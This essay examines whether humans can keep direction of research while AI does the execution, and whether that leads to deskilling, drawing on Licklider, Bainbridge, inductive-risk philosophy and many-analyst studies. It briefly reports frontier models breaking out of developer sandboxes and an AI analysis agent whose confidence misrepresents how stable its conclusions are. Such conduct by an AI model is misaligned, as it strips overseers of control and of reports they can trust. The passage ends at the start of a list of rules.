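# AI Does the Thinking, Humans Set the Purpose: Feasibility and the Risk of Deskilling

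## The proposed division of labour between people and AI

Many scientists and companies propose dividing intellectual work between people and artificial intelligence (AI). People would keep direction, deciding which questions or goals to pursue, what limits apply, and what the results mean for people. AI would take over execution, which covers the reasoning, analysis and experiments that serve the chosen goal. For example, a cancer researcher would choose which tumour to study, rule out certain experiments, and judge what a finding means for patients, while the AI would read the literature, run the tests and analyse the data.

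Writers in several fields have made this proposal in nearly the same words. Oliver (2025), in *We're all philosophers now*, an essay for the AI company Faculty, assigned goal-setting to people and goal pursuit to AI. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, assign people goal-setting, moral judgment and the reading of context, and assign AI pattern recognition, inference and the integration of large amounts of information. In biology, the Stanford researcher Le Cong told the trade publication GEN that an AI should run the experiment while scientists frame objectives, set constraints, govern risks and interpret results. He compared this to a self-driving car, whose passengers set the destination and leave the driving to the car. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because a passenger can see whether the car has reached the right address,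 but a scientist who asks what causes a disease can't recognise the right answer on sight and has to judge the work that led to it.

### Licklider's partnership

The idea is much older than current AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider predicted a partnership in which people would "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations", while computers did the routine work in between. He had some evidence for this, but only from studying himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case, he spent several hours on arithmetic to make six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against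 noise comparable, and then saw what he needed within a few seconds.

He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible. This still supports the proposal, since handing over routine work would help people set direction by letting them choose problems on their merits.

In 1960, Licklider's "routine" work for computers meant plotting, converting data, running simulations, and testing hypotheses that people had supplied. Computers would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, in a "clearly secondary status". People would think up the mechanisms and remember who had done relevant work years earlier. Much of that human work has since moved to AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes AI agents that find results buried in old papers and connect them across fields. In *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (2026), a discussion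 among working scientists in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily (光明日报), the engineer Ye Tao warned against handing one's thinking to AI, but even he would let it generate candidate algorithms and research plans. Cong's list of tasks for people no longer includes hypotheses.

Licklider thought this division of labour might not last. He wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the partnership might be useful for 15 years, but added that the 15 could be 10 or 500. One of his two main aims was to involve computers in framing problems, rather than leave that to people alone. Oliver, by contrast, expects the division to last, provided that researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

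In late 2026, people can try this division of labour in practice. Leading models outpace human experts on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two collections of very hard academic and mathematical questions, according to Google DeepMind, and AI systems have proved theorems that had been open for decades. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, write code, run statistical analyses and recommend decisions. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that experiments at the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, run at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, while the staff set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, observe that expert work is shifting towards judgment calls as a result. Somebody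 also has to keep AI systems within limits. Cong's interview with GEN refers to the summer's "sandbox breakouts", in which frontier models got out of the closed environments their developers had set up.

### Two questions, and the terms they need

Whether the arrangement can work depends on whether people can direct work they do not do, and whether leaving that work to AI eventually destroys their ability to direct and check it. People often treat these two questions as one.

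Everyday examples suggest that people can direct work they don't do themselves. Oliver points to chief executives, investors and policymakers, whose job is mostly to decide which tasks are worth doing. But it can be hard to tell who is directing. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) separates executing a step from governing the activity, which means setting the goal and the criteria, deciding the next step, saying when to stop and making the final judgment. A person can govern while an AI does all the searching, calculating and drafting, or can type every sentence personally while following a framing of the problem and a standard of success that the AI suggested. Knowing who did the work is therefore not enough to establish who directed it. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it the "usual assumption" that experts who delegate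 to an agent still make the decisions that matter, and sets out to test it.

Even if people direct AI well today, the question of deskilling would remain. Many managers once did the work they now manage, and their judgment may come from having done it. If so, the arrangement could work for one generation and fail in the next.

Working scientists disagree about whether using AI will erode research skills. Ye, whose research combines data from several sensors, told 光明日报 that when a camera and a motion sensor fall out of sync, a researcher ought to keep asking where the error comes from, how much one millisecond matters compared with a few dozen microseconds, and whether to fix the problem in hardware or software. A researcher who asks an AI gets a fix, but may skip working out why it works and when it would fail. Chen Xiaole, a vice-dean of pharmacy in the same discussion, denies that research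 ability will decay. He cites a team that faced thousands of peptide sequences (short protein fragments), used AI screening to help choose 20 from 96 high-confidence candidates, and tested those 20 in the laboratory. In his view, this frees researchers for the steps that need scientific insight. Both speak from experience, and neither measured anyone's skill. An early-career biologist interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* deliberately limits AI use while acquiring skills to teach to future students.

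The dispute needs a few terms.

- Oversight is the ability to follow, check, correct and stop the work an AI does. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has it. An instructor who has dozed off has only the pedal.
- Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself, as with a shopping list.
- Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person or group once had. A driver who used to know the city, and after ten years of satellite navigation can't cross it without a phone, has lost a skill in this way.
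- Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because AI did the practice for them. The same driver's daughter, who learned with the navigation switched on, never knew the streets at all.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, such as turning into a closed road, past the sign, because the screen showed a right turn.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) relays a medical case that looks like never-skilling. A second-year resident, a doctor still in training, had a "flawless" AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that is mistaken for a real one.

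Offloading need not lead to any of these losses. Ru warns against treating every kind of offloading as general mental decline, and the effect seems to depend largely on how people use the tool. In substitute use, the AI replaces a person's own effort, as when a student has it write the essay. In complement use, it supports effort the person still makes, as when the student writes a draft and asks for objections. Researchers also have to distinguish how well someone performs with the AI from how well the same person performs after it is taken away. An AI can raise assisted performance while unaided performance falls.

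### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that delegation undermines oversight comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which in practice means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

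Automation first removes practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skill of this kind fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching doesn't replace this experience. Decades before anyone applied the word "never-skilling" to AI, Bainbridge reported a concern about the same problem, that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

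The operator is left with the hardest part of the job. People take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions and have more skill than average. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator responding to an alarm has to act without that knowledge.

Supervising an automated system requires sustained attention, which people are bad at maintaining. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

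An automated plant has a controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it does the job well. The controller weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant was automated because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail when they disagree. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She proposed that operators regularly control the plant by hand or practise on a simulator, and that computers make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where that is less efficient. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

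*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to judge plans, actions and requests for permission that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. After enough approvals, the user stops paying close attention.

Bainbridge's argument applies less clearly to research than this suggests. Her operators had minutes or seconds to respond, while a scientist can often set an AI's analysis aside and go through it the next week. Bainbridge noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit on attention therefore matters less for checking a research paper than for monitoring a reactor. The loss of practice and the difficulty of checking work better than one's own apply more directly.

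### Writing, calculators and AI

People have heard warnings like this before and mostly do not regret ignoring them. Plato objected to writing because he thought it would weaken memory. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, recalls that the printing press put copyists out of work and personal computers did the same to many secretaries.

There is quantitative evidence on this side as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. A third pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The finding on older adults is weak support, since people in good cognitive health may be more likely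 to use technology in the first place. The calculator studies are stronger evidence, but the pupils had teachers as well as calculators.

AI might differ from earlier tools in what it takes over. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, also does the composing, and it adapts to its user. Gutoreva and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge. One system now searches for, filters, synthesises and presents information, and the person may never see the evidence behind what it presents.

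The more important difference is probably how easily users can check the output. Someone who has forgotten long division can still use a calculator safely, because it almost never gets a sum wrong and a rough estimate catches a mistyped digit. AI systems make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and finding them can take the skill that the user has stopped practising. The worry should therefore be strongest where errors are hard to see, and weaker where there is an easy, independent check. Margondai and colleagues treat the claim that AI breaks the historical pattern as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, which seems right. Gutoreva and colleagues would add that the danger is unstructured delegation rather than deskilling itself.

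### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can use philosophical argument to examine whether a purpose can be separated at all from the thinking that serves it, but not to find out how often a working analyst loses control of an analysis. They can use mathematical models to work out what follows if, say, skill decays at a given rate and people delegate whenever it benefits them in the short run. The models show the conditions under which people end up worse off, but not whether those conditions hold.

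Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI give the clearest evidence of cause. However, most are short, while the loss of skill that Bainbridge described could take years, and experiments that record only assisted performance cannot detect deskilling. Measurements of professionals at work cover longer periods, but other things change in the meantime. For example, when doctors' unaided detection rate in colonoscopies fell after AI was introduced, critics replied that the patients before and after had differed. Usage records and surveys show what people hand over to AI and how they feel about it, but generally don't measure what they could still do alone.

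Fields where AI already does much of the research show how human direction works in practice. They also make it necessary to distinguish verified results, which a person or program has checked and found correct, from understood results, which people can also explain, defend and contest. Mathematics has unusually firm ways of checking results, so success there may not carry over to economics or medicine.

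AI research has contributed little on skill loss. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found no papers on deskilling in a keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. Such a search misses papers that use other words, but the gap is large. Most of what researchers know about skill loss comes from studies of doctors, students, pilots and office workers, who often used much weaker systems than people use now.

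## Can purpose be separated from the thinking that serves it?

The proposal to leave direction to people and execution to AI rests on the assumption that aims can be cleanly separated from reasoning. They can be on the view philosophers call instrumental reason, according to which thinking can find only the means to an end, while the end itself comes from somewhere else, such as desire or upbringing.

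David Hume gave the best-known statement of the view that reason serves our purposes but doesn't set them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", though he allowed that reasoning can correct a desire by showing that the thing desired does not exist or that the chosen means will not get it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon was blunter in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He compared reason to a gun for hire and wrote that it can't tell people where to go, and "at best it can tell us how to get there".

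If Hume and Simon are right, people lose no control by delegating the thinking. Someone who wants the shortest road between two towns can leave the whole calculation to a machine, because nothing it finds will change what "shortest" means. But in much intellectual work, the aims change or become definite only while somebody works on the means, so a person who has handed over that work may never learn that there was a decision to make about the aims.

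### Finding out what one wants

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people cannot properly value an end until they know what reaching it involves. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and soon the villagers burn down a house whenever they want pork for dinner. Nobody who considered the loss of the house would want pork on those terms. Dewey called people's aims "ends-in-view", meaning provisional plans that guide action and change as people learn what achieving them requires.

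Suppose a health ministry asks an AI for the cheapest way to shorten waiting lists for surgery, and the cheapest way is to stop referring patients over 80. An official doing the analysis would come across this option and realise that the ministry didn't want to shorten the lists by excluding older patients, but might not realise this if given only the finished plan, with its new referral rules in an appendix.

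A follower of Hume can reply that the ministry wanted fair treatment all along. The analysis exposed a clash between two wants it already had, so reasoning still only found means. This reply probably succeeds as philosophy, but it doesn't show that the division of labour can work. The ministry gave the AI only one of its wants, and nobody thought of the other until someone saw the option. Simon himself described a similar process in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he compared long-term planning to painting in oils. Each new patch of colour gives the painter ideas, and the goal changes as the picture fills in.

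In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

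Wiener's warning applies when a machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for people to notice a mistake and correct it. A scientist who reads an AI's work every evening and can stop it can start with a badly stated purpose and correct it along the way. A scientist who reads only the final report is closer to the position Wiener described, even if no disaster follows.

### Making a vague aim definite

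Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends* contradicted him. David Wiggins developed Kolnai's point in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), though he thought Aristotle had been misread. In Wiggins's example, someone who wants a good holiday usually knows how to book one but lacks a definite idea of what would count as good. If they settle on a week of walking with no telephone, they have worked out what they wanted rather than found a means to it.

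Research questions are often vague in the same way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and had each one independently test six hypotheses, including one about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 per cent a year. Both can be right, because the dollar figure also depends on the share price. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between agents' estimates, and the right choice depends on why somebody asked the question.

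A careful client could have specified dollars at the start, but only if they knew the choice existed, and the AI's answer may not reveal it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares. Anyone who relied on those agents alone would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume was falling.

### How much evidence is enough

Kolnai and Wiggins were writing about practical decisions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter into questions of fact, which a defender of the division might hope to exempt because their answers don't depend on what anybody wants. He set aside the point that scientists use values to choose their problems, because his opponents could answer that this choice comes before the science starts. He argued instead that values enter into the science itself.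 No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to ban a chemical, and let P be the probability that the chemical is harmful. A needless ban causes a loss L_false, and missing a real harm causes a loss L_miss. The ban is needless with probability 1 − P, so the expected loss from banning is (1 − P) × L_false. The expected loss from leaving the chemical on sale is P × L_miss. Banning is better when the second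 number is larger, which simplifies to:

P > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two losses are equal, say 1 and 1, the regulator should ban the chemical when P is above 0.5. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad as a needless ban, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.3. A regulator who weighs the losses equally leaves the chemical on sale, because that has an expected loss of 0.3, against 0.7 for a ban. A regulator who considers a missed harm nine times as bad bans it, because leaving it on sale has an expected loss of 2.7, against 0.7 for a ban. They reach opposite decisions even though they agree on the evidence. An AI that reports "no sufficient evidence of harm" has also applied a threshold, which depends on how someone weighed the two losses.

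The probability of 0.3 is the same for both regulators in this calculation, which also suggests a way out. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and instead report probabilities, leaving other people to decide what to do with them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that it was safe could be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. Accepting or rejecting the hypothesis for everybody would fail one of them, so the scientist serves them better by giving both the same probability.

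In the best philosophical case for dividing the work between people and AI, the AI would report a probability, such as 0.3, and people would decide how bad each possible outcome would be.

Rudner had already argued that someone who determines that the probability is 0.3 has accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.3, and so has made a value judgment after all. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He seems right that there is no contradiction, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and added others. His view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence yields probabilities, and it does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning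 them probabilities.

### Choices hidden in the probability

Douglas (2000) made a more damaging objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argued that scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, and that the people who receive that probability never hear about those risks.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed rats different doses for two years and then examined slides of the livers for tumours. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the female rats' slides in 1980, and seven pathologists convened at the paper industry's request did so again in 1990. Nobody repeated the experiment. The table gives the number of rats with liver tumours in each count.

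| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three groups found significantly more tumours in rats given the two higher doses of dioxin than in undosed rats, but they disagreed about the size of the increase. The 1990 group used a newer classification system that was supposed to make things clearer, but still had to settle cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous will miss fewer cancers than one who calls them all harmless, but will raise more false alarms. Douglas reports that the lower count led Maine to relax its regulation.

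Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally keep such leanings from distorting the comparison. It could not work here because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could tell from the slide which rats had received them.

This undermines the arithmetic. Suppose one way of reading the slides gives a 0.3 probability of harm and another gives 0.08. The cautious regulator, whose threshold is 0.1, bans the chemical in the first case and allows it in the second. She has set her losses explicitly and applied them correctly, but someone else's treatment of borderline slides has still decided the outcome.

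Douglas found similar choices at other stages. In a study of a given size, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Scientists also had to choose whether to assume that dioxin has a safe dose. Acceptable levels were about 100 times higher in countries that assumed a safe dose than in countries that did not.

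She also says that nearly everyone already accepts a role for values in choosing the problem, using the results, and setting ethical limits on method. These closely match the tasks people would keep under the proposed division. If she is right, people could keep all these tasks and still lose control of value judgments that affect the answer.

She acknowledges limits to her argument. Values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. A scientist need not weigh social consequences where there is hardly any uncertainty, or where a mistake would have no effect outside the research. She gives the coherence of atom beams as an example. The argument is therefore much stronger for toxicology than for pure mathematics.

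Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument from inductive risk establishes. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) respond to Brian MacGillivray's defence of value-free risk assessment. They grant that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that enquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning is flawed, then repairs it, partly by considering the form in which advisers must communicate. An adviser who must call a probability of 0.3 either "unlikely" or "possible" may sway the decision with either word.

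When an AI does the analysis, Jeffrey's scheme works in practice only if the AI's stated confidence is reliable. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, on 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with small changes that should not have mattered, such as an irrelevant extra column or a hint about the expected answer, and another 100 times after every column had been shuffled to destroy any real relationship. For six of the datasets, the evidence did not properly support a "yes", although a single run might have given one. The agent's stated confidence was also a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

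Better models may well fix the calibration. They could also make Jeffrey's scheme more practical than it was in 1956, because an AI can repeat the whole analysis under each reading of the doubtful slides and report how much the answer changes. Somebody would still have to decide which readings are reasonable.

### Many analysts, one dataset

The dioxin case is a single dispute with a lot of money at stake, and it might be unusual. To find out how much ordinary analytical choices matter, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The records covered 2,053 players and every referee they had played under in their careers.

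Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31 (1 means no difference). The teams used 21 different combinations of background variables, such as a player's position or league. Their expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of each other's methods did not readily explain why their results differed.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a larger exercise with milder results. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same size of effect as the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Someone who delegates such an analysis and wants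 only a yes or no will usually get the answer another competent analyst would have given. They are less likely to get the same effect size, which policy often depends on.

AI analysts disagree too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the football one. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes the kind of ambiguity that arose between dollars and shares. A second AI then checked each run and rejected about a third as invalid. The remaining analyses of American survey data on television news and political views still included both positive and negative estimates.

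The study also varied the agent's instructions. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions openly encouraged a hunt for a positive result than when they were most sceptical. The checking AI narrowed this gap but did not close it. People who direct an AI can therefore push its analysis towards the answer they want, and when runs are cheap, they can also do several and pick the result they like.

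Asking the agents to review one another did not bring them into agreement. In the stock fund experiment, Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers criticise each report. Afterwards, 42 per cent of the agents changed their measure, but the overall spread stayed almost the same. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, 87 per cent of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

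These experiments are good evidence that execution contains choices that change the answer. They are weaker evidence for Rudner's and Douglas's claim about values, because analysts may choose a method out of habit or training without thinking about consequences, and prior beliefs explained little in the football study. The AI experiments also used models that newer ones have surpassed. Stronger models should make fewer outright mistakes, but the choice between dollars and shares was not a mistake, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

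### Judgment as a skill

If some judgments about purpose come up only during the work, people who leave the work may also lose practice in making them. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a similar argument about moral judgment. Following Aristotle, she treats it as a skill that people acquire through repeated practice in real situations. She argues that machines could weaken moral skills as factory machines weakened craft skills, by taking away the practice that maintains them. A soldier who no longer decides when to hold fire, or a family that leaves the care of an elderly parent to a robot, gets less practice at the judgments those tasks demand.

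Vallor did not think this was inevitable, and argued that the same technologies could strengthen moral skill if people designed and used them for that purpose. Directing AI might also give scientists more practice at setting purpose, since a scientist who directs ten AI projects may face more decisions about aims and limits in a week than one who cleans data faces in a month.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) also treat judgment as something that grows from character and experience. They describe a military system that correctly identifies enemy soldiers as lawful targets but misses the reasons not to attack them on this occasion. They conclude that machines lack this judgment, because people would already have programmed it in if they could write it down as rules. That conclusion seems hasty, since current AI systems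 learn from examples a great deal that nobody ever wrote down as rules.

Vallor's argument would apply even if an AI judged borderline slides as well as any pathologist. People who intended to keep the final say would still need to know what a borderline slide looks like and what follows from classifying it either way. Whether they can learn that by directing the work, or only by doing it, is an empirical question, and Vallor offered no measurements.

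### What people can settle in advance

People can decide some of the direction before the work starts. They can choose the topic, set a budget, and forbid certain methods, such as experiments on people without their consent. They can state the costs of error if they know exactly which decision the result will serve, as the regulator in the calculation did. They can also delegate safely when they can state the goal completely and check success independently. A theorem written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs step by step, comes close to meeting both conditions. Hume's and Simon's accounts fit such cases well.

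Other parts of setting a purpose require involvement in the work. People cannot decide in advance what every vague word in a question should mean, how to treat unexpected evidence, or whether a drawback discovered halfway through makes the goal not worth pursuing. They also cannot set one standard of proof for a result that many users will apply to decisions with very different stakes.

People can stay in contact with an analysis without doing it by hand. Gao and Xiao later built a system in which some AI agents list the defensible choices behind a published result, others check that list and the code, and the system runs the valid combinations. The median cost was $56 per paper across ten papers. In one paper, the published conclusion held in 58 per cent of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative. A person can decide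 which definition matters without redoing the statistics.

But people can only choose between options that someone has identified. In the stock fund experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data. None used the kind of year-on-year comparison that 58 per cent of human teams had chosen in an earlier study with similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. Noticing the omission required knowledge of how human analysts had approached the problem.

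## Arguments for and against keeping research under human direction

Even if people can keep control of research they no longer carry out, they may need a reason to do so once AI is better at it. Many defences of human scientists rely on something AI still does badly, so they weaken as AI improves. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, give a defence intended to survive such progress. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but not that it shares human goals.

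Some writers imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, and they think people should use it. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, and nobody could carry on the research if the oracle went away.

### What science is for

Their principle is that science must aim for "durable, collective human understanding of the world", and that this understanding should serve what people want and value. Understanding means more than knowledge. A patient can know from a reliable doctor that a drug works, but understands this only after grasping why. Because the understanding is collective, no single scientist has to grasp everything, as long as people do so between them and can check one another. It is durable if each generation passes the ability to understand on to the next, which an archive of correct results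 does not achieve. It should serve human ends because the facts alone do not settle which questions are worth asking.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of understanding:

- Comprehension: people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment: people can challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it.
- Capability retention: the community can still do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

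Heavy reliance on AI is expected to do the most damage to researchers' ability to assess work critically and to retain their skills. A research group might follow an AI's explanation of its climate model, yet be unable to find a flaw in the model or build another one.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for keeping research under human direction. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a society notice and correct failures, including those of the AI it relies on. And people who cannot contest what is happening to them are not governing themselves. The second reason is probably the most persuasive to someone who doesn't already value understanding, but Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would carry less weight if people could verify that AI systems pursued human goals. The other two would remain, but they are value judgments, which a person could reject without getting any fact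 wrong.

### A test for delegating research tasks

Under this principle, researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group can still explain, defend and challenge the results without it, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and the communities affected by research have authority over its goals and uses, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that this boundary is not always clear, since a choice of method can include a judgment about how serious an error would be (the problem of inductive risk). The two groups must then sometimes decide together.

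Under the test, researchers can delegate the most in validation, where they check that their own results reproduce. An AI can verify a proof they wrote, generate test cases for their software, or trace every quotation in a study back to the original interview. Researchers lose nothing by delegating these checks, because they already understand the work. An AI can also correct minor errors, such as a mislabelled axis. But if an error changes the result, the researchers have to learn what went wrong and why the correction is right, or they can no longer defend the claim.

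An AI can rank thousands of drug candidates faster than any team, but choosing which questions to pursue depends on what people care about. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want a named researcher to answer for each question pursued, give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They do not require the researcher to think of the question first, because nobody could check. That is sensible, but it makes the requirement easy to meet in form only, since an AI that ranks the candidates can also supply good reasons for a busy researcher to repeat. The authority to reject proposals does little good unless the researcher knows enough about the other candidates to see when to use it.

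The test also leaves the final interpretation of results to researchers, who should, as good practice, form their own reading before they see the AI's. Heidari and Mohseni think this order matters even when the AI is right, because people who start from its interpretation skip the effort that builds understanding. Since nobody can check the order when researchers work in private, Heidari and Mohseni propose testing whether researchers understand their results. Reviewers would ask authors to defend an interpretation without AI, and doctoral students would perform analyses live in their qualifying examinations. This may be the most useful proposal in the paper, because an examiner can easily find out whether a student can explain an analysis, even without knowing how the student used AI.

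The recommendations do less for people who have already trained. They call for early-career researchers to practise the skill-building parts of each phase without AI until they are competent, after which they can rely on it more. This guards against never-skilling, but not against the loss of existing skill that Bainbridge described. Heidari and Mohseni point out that senior researchers already do less of the execution as their careers progress. But those researchers usually have students who do that work and ask them awkward questions, and AI may replace the students too.

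The way the paper was written suggests that an AI can supply much of an argument's framing while people remain in charge of it. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude then identified four of the main objections, suggested wording that became the basis for the principle's definition and the two-part test, and drafted several passages that she edited, including the reply about whether AI could join the scientific community. Both authors take responsibility for the result, so the paper's rules appear to allow this use of AI. But the paper also says that fields such as philosophy, where argument and prose are hard to separate, may reasonably restrict AI as a writing assistant, and much of the paper is philosophy.

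### Results that nobody understands yet

Researchers who follow the test may still fall behind. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check even if no person understands them.

The result is then verified but not understood. Heidari and Mohseni regard any verified result, whether checked by replication or by formal proof, as only potential progress until people understand it. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI in mathematics, also bases its norms on the value of understanding. Suppose AI verifies 1,000 results a year and people can come to understand only 200 of them. The backlog then grows by 800 a year, and it grows faster if AI speeds up.

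They propose four rules for managing the gap:

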